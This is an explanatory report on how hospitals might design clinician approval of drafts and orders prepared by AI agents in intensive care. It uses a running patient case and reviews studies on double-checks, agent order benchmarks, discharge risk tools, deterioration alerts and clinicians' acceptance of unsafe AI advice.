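The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors when the rules required a double-check (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When the rules did not require one, nurses still chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 doses, and errors were less likely in those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses who ask for a check because they feel unsure may also look more carefully, but the researchers could not separate this effect from other differences between the doses. They also observed only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether such checks work. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, so a twenty-bed unit that double-checked ten doses per patient per day would spend about 21 hours a day on them.

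Simulations show that double-checks can miss errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 drug ordering or preparation errors that the double-check could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where nurses had checked the step that was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Working conditions probably contribute as much to these failures as carelessness does. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers.

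The evidence from intensive care is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but a missed dose is easier to notice than a wrong one. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs were more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked all drugs, but units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Since the units counted their own errors, some may have been better at noticing them.

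None of these studies involved AI, but they bear on how a hospital should design sign-off. An agent's draft makes the resident's review a primed check, because the resident sees the drafted dose of 0.03 units per minute before thinking about what the dose should be. For a few dangerous drugs, the system could have the resident enter the intended dose before it shows the draft. This would use up some of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense only where a wrong dose could do serious harm within minutes.

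### How well agents prepare orders

Most evidence on how well AI agents prepare orders comes from simulations, and results vary greatly by task. *PhysicianBench*, published in May 2026, contains 100 tasks adapted from cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. A typical task takes 27 steps, such as finding results, interpreting them, creating orders and writing a plan. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in three out of three attempts. Later models will probably score higher.

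Agents most often failed to carry out actions because they wrote the right action in their notes but never created the order. A doctor who approved such a note could reasonably believe that the patient would get the drug. Approving a plan and approving the orders must be separate steps, and the system should list the existing orders next to the plan. Agents also often reached broadly the right conclusion but left out a dose or a monitoring plan, and a tired reader may not notice the omission.

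*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a narrower set of problems. The agent, MIRA, worked through 574 emergency department cases reconstructed from a Boston hospital's records, covering eight diagnoses, including appendicitis and pneumonia. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and requested procedures. In the 311 cases that four board-certified physicians also worked through, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the physicians 78.1%. Across all 574 cases, MIRA's accuracy was lowest for pneumonia, Mrs Pryce's infection, at 72.4%.

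One physician examined 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients, field by field:

| Field | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 457 | 11 |
| Units | 460 | 8 |
| Frequency | 464 | 4 |
| Route | 453 | 15 |

The software let MIRA choose only from valid options in fields such as the route, but 15 of the routes it chose were still wrong for the patient. The 468 also include drugs that patients were already taking at home, which MIRA only had to record. In a separate safety review of the same patients, the physician found no dangerous drug interactions or allergy conflicts, though 56 patients are too few to rule out rare ones.

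MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures that the original hospital had recorded, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. In a simulation, requesting a procedure only means choosing the right code. Nobody checked the operator's privileges, asked for consent or paused the team. The study did not set out to test placing a central line or adjusting drugs for a patient in shock.

Both MIRA and the agents in *PhysicianBench* sent their orders straight into a test record, with no doctor to sign them. The results therefore describe the drafts that a reviewer would receive. How many errors get past the reviewer depends on two rates:

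errors after sign-off = e × (1 − c)

Here e is the share of drafts that contain an error, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. MIRA got 11 of 468 doses wrong, so its e is about 2.4%. If reviewers caught 90% of these errors, about one order in 430 would still have a wrong dose after the reviewer signed it, compared with one in 85 if they caught half. An agent with twice MIRA's error rate would be safer with reviewers who catch 90% of errors than MIRA would be with reviewers who catch half. The two rates may also be connected, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Simulated accuracy also leaves out correct drafts that a reviewer wrongly rejects and the time patients wait for approval.

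*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to ordinary work. In each of its 324 sessions, a physician gives an assistant four requests in a row, often in shorthand such as "given all this", and some requests require the assistant to write to the record. Leading models were unreliable. But the physician's requests were fixed in advance, so the benchmark did not measure review either.

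Ferber and colleagues want physicians to keep approving treatment recommendations. They expect hospitals to start with limited, frequent tasks, such as listing the drugs a patient takes at home or suggesting orders that follow a guideline.

### Where approval belongs

Approval is worth having when it prevents more harm than the wait causes. For a given kind of action, this means

e × c × H > D

where e is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, c the chance that the approver notices, H the harm that a wrong action would do before anyone could reverse it, and D the average harm from waiting. Only patients with a wrong proposal benefit from the approval, but every patient waits. If 2% of proposals are wrong and the approver catches half of them, approval prevents one wrong action in a hundred. It is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than a hundred times as much harm as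 the average wait.

No hospital knows these numbers precisely, but it can get a rough answer from three questions: whether staff can undo the action before it does lasting harm, how soon the patient needs it, and what a delay would do to the patient. If staff can quickly undo an action that the patient needs at once, a doctor should approve limits in advance. If staff cannot undo the action and the patient can wait, a person should approve each instance. The decision is difficult when staff cannot undo the action and the patient cannot wait. It then helps to approve the smallest urgent part immediately and leave the rest for a fuller check.

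The nurse needs no further approval to change the noradrenaline rate within the ordered range. The drug wears off within minutes, so the nurse can quickly correct a rate that is slightly too high, while low blood pressure deprives the organs of oxygen. The agent may suggest changes to the nurse but should not control the pump, because nobody has tested it as a closed-loop device. Adding vasopressin requires the resident's signature, because it can reduce blood flow to the gut and fingers and wears off more slowly. The resident is already at the bedside and can sign within a minute. If the hospital also requires the intensivist's approval, it should set a rule for when the intensivist does not answer. With a pressure of 58, it would be sensible to let the resident start vasopressin after five minutes and keep calling.

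Suppose the laboratory rings at three o'clock to report that Mrs Pryce's blood contains a bacterium that her current antibiotic is unlikely to kill. Staff cannot take back a dose, and an allergic reaction can be fatal, but in septic shock each hour without effective treatment is dangerous. The order should therefore have two parts. The resident signs for one dose of the new drug now. The software blocks that dose only if her record shows a serious allergy, and a pharmacist can release the block by telephone. The pharmacist then reviews the dose, kidney function and interactions before the second dose. The intensivist can wait until the morning round to decide whether to continue, change or stop the course, and the agent's draft can set out the culture results for that decision.

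Placing a central line can collapse a lung or puncture an artery, which can do lasting damage, and Mrs Pryce can wait half an hour as long as the cannula in her forearm works. The team should therefore fully check the indication, privileges and consent, and pause before the procedure. The agent should only prepare the paperwork. If the cannula fails and her blood pressure collapses, waiting becomes more dangerous than going ahead. The team can then use the emergency exception and call a supervisor while the resident prepares the equipment. They should still confirm the patient and the site aloud, which takes a few seconds.

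## Approval before a patient enters or leaves intensive care

Six days later, Mrs Pryce no longer needs the ventilator or drugs to support her blood pressure, and the morning team thinks she could go to a ward. The staff who approved her vasopressin checked the same order in turn, but a move between wards needs two departments to agree, one to give up responsibility for the patient and the other to accept it. The move also frees or fills a bed that somebody else may need.

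### Who has to agree

Arrangements differ between countries and hospitals, but most moves involve four parties.

| | Into intensive care | Out to a ward | To another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending team | Explains what the patient needs that the ward cannot give | Judges that the patient no longer needs intensive care | Explains why the patient has to go, and prepares them for the journey |
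| Accepting team | Judges whether intensive care is likely to help | Agrees to take over, and confirms that the ward can provide the care | Accepts the patient, usually by telephone |
| Bed manager | Finds a bed and a nurse for it | Finds a ward bed | Confirms the bed at the other end and arranges transport |
| Senior doctor | Decides who comes first if beds are short | Makes the final decision to discharge | Decides whether the patient is fit to travel |

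A transfer is therefore a joint authorisation:

move(p, t) = released ∧ accepted ∧ bed available ∧ fit to move

All four conditions must be true at the time of the move, t. The intensivist cannot accept Mrs Pryce on the ward doctor's behalf, because the ward doctor will be responsible for her that night. Each approval can also go out of date on its own. If the intensivist releases her at nine in the morning and a bed comes free at five, the judgement that she was well enough is eight hours old. An agent could show what has changed since then and draft the transfer summary, but each party should record its own agreement. When a ward patient's heart stops, the team moves the patient first and records the approvals afterwards.

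Veeva's *Evaluation of clinical implementation of machine learning based decision support* reproduces a Dutch trial protocol that describes how doctors decide on discharge. After the morning handover, intensivists, trainees, nurses and visiting specialists pick out the patients who seem ready, taking into account what the receiving ward can provide. The lead intensivist makes the final decision and may change it if a patient gets worse or if beds are short and the unit needs to admit others.

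### Estimating the risk of leaving

Pacmed Critical, a tool from the Dutch company Pacmed, estimates the probability that a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving. Thoral, Fornasa and colleagues developed its model from 14,105 admissions to one Amsterdam unit and tested it on 3,929 later admissions to the same unit (*Explainable Machine Learning on AmsterdamUMCdb for ICU Discharge Decision Support*, 2021). In the development data, 5.3% of discharges were followed by a return or death within seven days. In the test, given one patient who returned or died and one who did neither, the model ranked the first as the higher risk 78% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.78). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

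When set to alert at a predicted risk of 6%, the model flagged 72% of the patients who returned or died. But only 15% of the patients it flagged returned or died, so a unit that kept every flagged patient would keep 85 in every 100 unnecessarily. Thoral and colleagues estimated that acting on the predictions could cut the 5.3% risk by a relative 14%, or about seven fewer events per 1,000 discharges. This estimate comes from modelling, not from patients whose discharge the tool changed.

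The model did less well in Leiden, another Dutch university hospital with similar patients. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, found an AUC of 72% there, which rose to 79% after they retrained the model on Leiden's own records. They could not identify exactly which differences between the hospitals had caused the drop. The retrained model's AUC was 79% for surgical patients, who made up most of the admissions, but 62% for internal medicine patients, with a confidence interval (44% to 79%) that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Mrs Pryce, who came in with pneumonia, would probably be in the internal medicine group.

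A model can rank patients fairly well and still give the wrong probabilities. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) exchanged models between three Dutch hospitals, using data from 44,837 patients and deliberately not recalibrating the models locally. Of the heart surgery patients at the Amsterdam university hospital, 2.2% returned or died, but models from the other two hospitals predicted averages of 6.0% and 8.5%. With the alarm set at 6%, these models would put the average heart surgery patient there at or above the threshold. Some predictions were too low. One hospital's model predicted 6.7% for another's remaining patients, but the true figure was 10.8%. Dam had worked part-time for Pacmed and so had no obvious motive to exaggerate these faults.

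Dam and colleagues describe three hospitals where doctors already use the tool in clinical practice, each with a version trained on its own records. According to ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026), Santeon, a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals, began introducing it in 2023 and started a second phase in 2024 to spread it across the group.

Evidence on whether the tool helps patients has come more slowly. The Dutch protocol describes a pilot in which hospitals switch the tool off for three to six months, on for three to six, and then off again. The intensivist writes down a risk estimate before seeing the software's, then reconsiders the decision. This design is good because it can show how often the tool changes a doctor's mind and whether it predicts better than the doctor. Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists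 Amsterdam and Leiden as the sites, a target of 1,500 patients, a planned end date of June 2023 and a status of "unknown". In 2025, Dam and colleagues still called for prospective studies of the clinical benefit.

Some researchers instead compare a model's decisions with those doctors made in the past. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (2025) reports that models closely mirrored physicians' behaviour and identified patients who were ready for discharge earlier. Agreement with past decisions is weak evidence of safety, because some patients were discharged when the unit was full. Identifying patients earlier may shorten their stay in intensive care by a day, but it may also lead to some being discharged too soon.

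### What intensive care physicians would accept

van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, surveyed physicians at the Amsterdam and Leiden hospitals in 2021, before either put the tool into clinical use. Of the 93 they contacted, 64 replied, and those with an interest in AI may have been likelier to do so. Nearly all the respondents (59) thought a discharge tool could be valuable, and 58 were willing to consult it before deciding. Most (57) wanted to see which factors had contributed to a prediction. Only 26 agreed that AI understood their work well enough to support them.

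A newer Leiden model is meant to meet the demand for reasons. It sorts patients into five groups with simple definitions, ICT&health reported in August 2026. Patients in one group have a white blood cell count that rises substantially in the 24 hours before planned discharge, and they are more than three times as likely as the average patient to return to intensive care. A doctor who sees that reason can look for an infection, so it is more useful than a percentage alone. The model is not yet in clinical use.

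The physicians disagreed widely about how high the predicted risk should be before they postponed a discharge. The median threshold was 40% in Leiden and 20% in Amsterdam, where two intensivists had helped to develop the tool. Nobody had told the physicians that only about 5% of patients return to intensive care or die, or that most predictions are close to that figure. A physician with a 40% threshold would therefore very rarely postpone a discharge because of the tool.

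De Hond and colleagues calculated the net benefit of the retrained model by counting the patients it correctly flagged and subtracting a penalty for false alarms. Per 1,000 discharges, the net benefit fell from 35 patients with the alarm threshold at 5% to 15 at 10% and 5 at 20%. They describe the first figure as a reduction of 3.5 percentage points in readmission or death, but that would be true only if a longer stay prevented both outcomes in every patient the model correctly flagged.

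One physician would accept a high risk of readmission but not of death, and the tool combines the two risks into one score. In Leiden's records, readmissions outnumbered deaths by more than four to one, so a high score mostly reflects the risk of readmission, which this physician minds less. Showing the two risks separately would help.

Of the 64 physicians, 47 said they also took bed availability into account, and several would accept a high risk of readmission if the discharge freed a bed for, say, a liver-transplant patient. Half thought the tool would be relevant to bed coordinators. But a coordinator with a ranked list may treat the patient with the lowest score as the next to leave before a doctor has examined anyone. Coordinators need to know which patients the doctors have released, and they can do their job without the scores.

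### When somebody else needs the bed

The physicians' comment about the liver-transplant patient can be put as a calculation. Suppose Mrs Pryce might leave today or stay one more day. Let p be the probability that she returns or dies if she leaves today, f the share of such events that another day would prevent, and H the harm of one event. Leaving today then carries an avoidable expected harm of p × f × H. Staying has its own cost, C, because intensive care exposes her to infections and disturbs her sleep. If nobody else needs the bed, she should stay when

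p × f × H > C, that is, when p > C ÷ (f × H)

With the invented values H = 100, f = 0.25 and C = 1.5, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ (100 × 0.25) = 6%. The tool predicts 12% for Mrs Pryce, which is above the threshold, so she should stay.

Now suppose a man in the emergency department has severe pancreatitis and failing lungs, and hers is the only bed that could come free. If he waits a day, he suffers an expected harm W, which counts as a further cost of keeping her:

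threshold = (C + W) ÷ (f × H)

| Harm to the waiting patient (W) | Threshold | Mrs Pryce, at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | Stays |
| 2 | 14% | Leaves |
| 5 | 26% | Leaves |
| 8.5 | 40% | Leaves |

Her risk is the same in every row. A tool that reads only her record can estimate p but not W, which depends on how ill the man is, how soon another bed will come free and whether another hospital could take him. A fixed alarm at 6% builds in assumptions about all three that nobody has checked.

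Under team-scoped access, her nurse's agent cannot open the man's record. Giving every agent wider access would expose many records and still not settle how much risk one patient should bear for another. Instead, the bed manager can tell the intensivist how many people are waiting, how urgent each case is and when the next bed should be free. The intensivist can then speak to the emergency doctor and weigh the two patients' needs.

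The tool also does not estimate f, and f can affect who should leave. Suppose another patient has a predicted risk of 8%, but an extra day would prevent half of such events. That patient stands to lose 0.08 × 0.5 × 100 = 4 units by leaving today, while Mrs Pryce stands to lose only 3, so choosing by predicted risk would send the wrong patient out first. There may also be an intermediate option, such as a medium care unit, where staff watch patients more closely than on a ward. De Hond and colleagues left discharges to such units out of their analysis, so the tool's estimate would not apply to that choice.

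### A nurse between the alert and the ward

Unlike the man with pancreatitis, a patient who is getting worse on a ward may not yet have anyone asking for an intensive care bed. Kaiser Permanente, an American health group, built an alert programme to find such patients in its Northern California hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme. Every hour, a statistical model estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it raised an alert when that risk reached 8%. This produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about 17 a day in a hospital with 580 patients outside intensive care, and caught 49% of deteriorations.

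Specially trained nurses working remotely, not ward staff, received the alerts and first read the patient's chart. If the case needed attention, they contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rescue plan might include a move to intensive care. The remote nurses then checked that staff followed the procedure. The rapid-response nurses were on duty day and night and had no patients of their own.

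Nineteen hospitals started the programme on different dates between August 2016 and January 2019. In 15,487 hospital stays, a patient reached the alert threshold while the programme was running at that hospital. Escobar and colleagues compared these stays with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running.

| | Programme active | Not yet active |
|---|---|---|
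| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimated an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 26 stays with an alert. Admissions to intensive care also fell. Mortality was no worse among patients without alerts, although the alerts might have drawn some staff attention away from them.

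The intermediate reviewer can stop needless alerts before they interrupt anyone, interpret the notes, which the score cannot do, and follow up if the ward does not act. The 12-hour warning leaves time for this review, since 15 minutes spent on the chart uses about 2% of it. The same review would be too slow for Mrs Pryce on her first night, with a blood pressure of 58.

Stanford Hospital sent its alerts directly to the patient's nurse and physician, who were instructed to meet and work through a checklist. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, precision and recall were both 20% at the chosen threshold in a validation study, so four in five alerts were false. A remote nurse might have stopped many of them. Escobar and colleagues also cite another hospital's automated score, which was sent without a remote nurse's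 review. Ward nurses largely ignored it, and it changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care.

The Kaiser study cannot isolate the reviewer's effect, although these comparisons make the reviewer look useful. Each hospital received the model, remote nurses, rapid-response staff, training and new procedures together. Clinicians at two pilot hospitals had seen the scores directly, but the researchers left both hospitals out of the main analysis because their procedures differed. Only the first three of the 19 hospitals started in random order. The researchers also found no clinically significant differences in patients' treatments or vital-sign checks, so they could not tell what staff had done to lower mortality or rule out a broader change in hospital culture. To measure the reviewer's contribution, a trial would have to give every hospital the same model and rapid-response staff,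 then randomise whether alerts went through a remote nurse or directly to the ward.

A remote reviewer also needs access to the records of patients whose care teams they don't belong to. Each alert could open one patient's record to one reviewer until the case closes. This access would be much narrower than giving every remote nurse permanent access to every hospital's records.

### Whose patient and whose drafts

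When a ward bed comes free for Mrs Pryce at five o'clock, the intensive care team has to lose its rights to read her record and place orders, and the ward team has to gain them. If the hospital builds its care-team list from bed locations, both changes happen when somebody updates her location, which may be an hour before or after she moves. It would be safer to change reading and ordering rights at different times.

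| From this moment | Intensive care team | Ward team |
|---|---|---|
| The ward accepts her | Reads and orders | Reads |
| She arrives and the ward team confirms it | Reads | Reads and orders |
| A day after arrival | No access unless the ward asks for advice | Reads and orders |

Both teams can read the patient's record at the same time with little risk, but if both can prescribe, they may duplicate or contradict each other's orders. Each clinician's agent should gain and lose the rights to read and prescribe when the clinician does.

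The extra day is a grace period in which the intensive care team can also answer the ward's questions. Some patients will return to intensive care during that day. *The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems* (2025) covers 185,241 admissions and reports that 1.9% of discharges were followed by an unplanned return within 24 hours, and 4.5% within 72 hours. A patient who returns later should not need a longer grace period, because the new admission restores the team's full access.

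If access ends too soon, the people at the bedside lose it first. Suppose the bed manager reserves the ward bed at 4:10 and the system immediately changes Mrs Pryce's recorded location to the ward. At 4:40 she is still in intensive care and becomes short of breath. Her nurse can no longer open her record without emergency access, and the resident's agent won't retrieve her latest blood gas result. The ward team can see the result, but they are two floors away and don't know she is short of breath.

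Access that ends too late causes different problems. Suppose the intensive care agent drafted an order for potassium at four o'clock, and nobody signed it before Mrs Pryce left the unit. At seven, the ward doctor sees a new blood result and orders potassium. At eight, the intensive care resident goes through the unsigned drafts and signs the old order. A pharmacist may notice the duplicate, but if not, Mrs Pryce could receive twice the intended dose and develop a dangerous heart rhythm.

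Before the patient leaves, an intensive care doctor should therefore sign, delete or hand over every draft. The ward doctor should receive a handed-over draft as a suggestion, with its time and the measurements behind it, and write a new order if the patient still needs the drug. Any draft that nobody has dealt with should expire when she arrives on the ward. An agent can list the drafts, but it should not decide which to sign, delete or hand over. Its scheduled tasks, such as rechecking her potassium at ten, also need a new owner or have to stop.

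Approval of a standing protocol should also be conditional on the patient's location, because an insulin protocol that relies on hourly glucose tests becomes unsafe on a ward that tests four times a day. Monitoring software can also leave a gap when a patient moves. A discharge tool is no longer in use once the patient leaves intensive care, and the Kaiser programme did not score patients who were still there. If a hospital with a similar programme records the move three hours late, neither tool will cover the patient's first three hours on the ward.

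The nurse-matching errors in Pennsylvania and the lingering access at Haukeland suggest that ordinary record systems handle these changes poorly, but neither finding shows how often this harms patients.

A move to another hospital usually involves two record systems as well as two teams. The accepting doctor needs to read about Mrs Pryce before the ambulance arrives, through a shared record, temporary access for a named person or a copy of her notes. The transport team needs the essentials on the way, in a form that works without a network connection. Unsigned drafts should not be sent, because the new hospital may stock different drug concentrations and use different pumps. A copy of the notes also stops updating once it is sent. If a blood culture turns positive the next morning, the result will appear in the first hospital's system, where nobody is treating her any more. The transfer form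 should name the doctor who will watch for such results and telephone the new hospital with them.

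## How often clinicians catch wrong advice before signing

The ward doctor who takes over Mrs Pryce's care has never met her, and knows most of what happened during her six days in intensive care from a summary that an agent drafted and the resident signed. The hospital relies on whoever signs to catch any errors in that summary, or in the vasopressin draft from her first night. Researchers have tried to measure how often clinicians catch such errors, mainly by giving them bad advice in simulations.

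### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a clinician might sign a draft order for 0.3 units of vasopressin a minute instead of 0.03. A resident who relies on an alert for low potassium may stop reading the potassium results and then miss a low value when the alert fails.

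The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that people rely too heavily on automation particularly when they are short of time or have too much to do. Hospitals often buy AI tools to relieve those same conditions. AHRQ also describes a generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. A resident who signs an agent's summary at midnight may therefore remember less of it when the ward calls at three than if they had written it.

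The opposite fault, algorithmic aversion, is an unjustified reluctance to use a tool's advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, consider it less dangerous in medicine, at least legally, because the patient tends to get the usual care. But the patient can still be harmed if the usual care is too slow. If the agent's vasopressin draft is right and the resident dismisses it out of distrust, Mrs Pryce's blood pressure stays at 58.

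### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that agents in her unit prepare 200 drafts a day, that 5% of them are wrong and that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented. With e as the error rate and c as the share of errors caught, as before, the number of wrong drafts signed each day is

200 × e × (1 − c) = 200 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 4

Ten drafts are wrong, reviewers stop six, and four take effect.

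Reviewers also reject some correct drafts. If they reject 10% of the 190 correct ones, the day looks like this:

| | Signed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts (10) | 4 | 6 |
| Correct drafts (190) | 171 | 19 |

Nineteen of the 25 rejections are mistakes, because correct drafts are far more common than wrong ones. A stricter reviewer might catch 80% of the wrong drafts but reject 20% of the correct ones. Two errors would then get through instead of four, and 38 correct drafts would be rejected instead of 19. This is worthwhile only if a signed error does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. An error in a potassium infusion could plausibly do that much harm, but an error in the wording of a progress note is unlikely to.

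The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall as the tool improves. AHRQ describes a vigilance decrement, in which people who monitor a highly reliable system become less watchful and miss the few errors it makes.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts a day | Share caught | Wrong drafts signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 20% | 4 |
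| 1% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

Halving the tool's error rate does not reduce the number of wrong drafts that take effect here if the share clinicians catch falls from 60% to 20%. Once fewer than 2% of drafts are wrong, fewer than four wrong drafts take effect each day even if nobody checks them, which is fewer than at the start. But this calculation treats all errors as equal. A better tool will probably make fewer absurd mistakes, and those that remain may be plausible and harder to spot.

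To measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice, somebody has to know which drafts were wrong. Counting the changes clinicians make is not enough, because they make fewer changes both when the tool improves and when they stop reading the drafts.

### How advice moves a prescription

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested how much advice changes the doses intensive care doctors prescribe. They used the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluid and vessel-narrowing drugs for patients with sepsis. Working on a computer, 86 doctors each prescribed for 16 patients from a set of 24. For some patients, they saw only the clinical details. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of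 the measurements that most influenced the AI's suggestion.

| Extra information | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | Shift in vessel-narrowing drug (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are differences, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without extra information. They were statistically significant for the AI's advice but not for the colleagues' doses. A difference of 90 ml an hour adds up to more than two litres of fluid over a day, so this is a real influence on treatment. Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, and several commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

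None of the advice was deliberately wrong, and nobody knows the best dose for any of these patients. The experiment therefore shows that doctors respond to advice, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

A yes-or-no choice also leaves out much of what doctors do with a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis. They treated the first patient without AI and the other three with versions of the AI Clinician that displayed progressively more supporting information. They could start, raise, lower or leave unchanged both the fluid and the vessel-narrowing drug.

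Their choices matched the AI's on both treatments in about 42% of decisions. Without seeing its advice, they would have matched it 33% of the time, so the advice had little effect by this measure. But the recordings revealed more varied behaviour:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout.
- Twelve negotiated with it. They accepted the drug but not the fluid, for example, or agreed with the plan but wanted to wait an hour.
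- Three accepted it whole when they felt unsure and dismissed it when they felt confident.
- Two always accepted at least part of it.

Some of the AI's advice was hard to take seriously. It sometimes recommended giving a patient 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The AI had learned from records divided into four-hour periods, many of which included little fluid.

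Negotiation produces treatments that nobody has evaluated. Without AI, 63% of the clinicians' decisions matched what most senior doctors in the study chose unaided. With AI, 50% did, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 72 AI-assisted decisions, 36 departed from the seniors' choice. Six of those fully matched the AI's advice, and the other 30 matched neither. If Mrs Pryce's resident accepts the vasopressin but halves the rate, evidence about the agent's drafts no longer applies to Mrs Pryce's treatment.

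Sivaraman and colleagues chose decisions where the AI differed from what most doctors in the historical records had done. But for two of the four patients, its recommendation matched what most of the senior doctors chose, so agreeing with it did not indicate undue trust. As in the 2023 dosing experiment, errors could not be counted because there was no correct answer.

### Deliberately unsafe doses

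In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring c. They built a mock intensive care room in London with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. The doctors then saw an AI recommendation that the researchers had made up, and could change their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

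Each doctor received six recommendations. Four were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |

The paper's summary reports that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. These figures are not comparable because only the 92% includes cases where doctors asked for a second opinion but would not have stopped the advice. Doctors stopped unsafe advice in about 63 trials, asked for help without stopping it in about seven, and did neither in about six.

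At these rates, the unit with 200 drafts a day would sign fewer than two of its ten wrong drafts, but it would also reject 55 of the 190 correct ones. The figure of 55 is probably too high. Doctors in the experiment prescribed very different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice, so a doctor could reject a safe recommendation in favour of another safe dose. Such a rejection takes extra time but may not harm the patient.

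Rejecting advice does not mean being unaffected by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence with a ratio:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, sees advice for 0.30 and settles on 0.15 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, an influence of 0.25. This ratio did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, the same influence changed some prescriptions more. The average shift in noradrenaline was 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. For Mrs Pryce, 0.08 would be about a third of the range her nurse may adjust the drug within. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked for help.

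Eye-tracking glasses successfully recorded where half the doctors (19) looked, and Nagendran and colleagues analysed the recordings in a 2024 paper. These doctors fixed their eyes on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so they noticed something odd. But they did not look significantly more at the four explanations on the screen (94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe). Festor and colleagues report that they also did not go back to the chart, monitor or patient to find out what was wrong.

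The experiment cannot establish that explanations are useless, because nineteen doctors were too few to detect a moderate difference. The researchers also used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the explanations gave no extra clue when the advice was dangerous, and doctors lost very little by skipping them.

### From the simulation room to the night shift

The 83% probably overstates how often doctors would catch errors on a real ward. One recommendation in three was unsafe, and the doses were extreme, so errors were common and easy to spot. The researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. The doctors had no time limit, and those in the eye-tracking analysis spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. At that pace, reviewing 200 drafts a day would take 18 hours of staff time. Vigilance would be most likely to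 fall after doctors had used the tool for months and found it nearly always right, and no doctor in the study had done so.

In other ways, a real ward could make errors easier to catch. Eleven of Sivaraman's 24 clinicians mentioned information they would gather at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. They regarded this as better evidence than anything the AI had. A doctor on a ward can also try a small change and watch its effect, whereas doctors in the London experiment made decisions about a single moment in each patient's illness.

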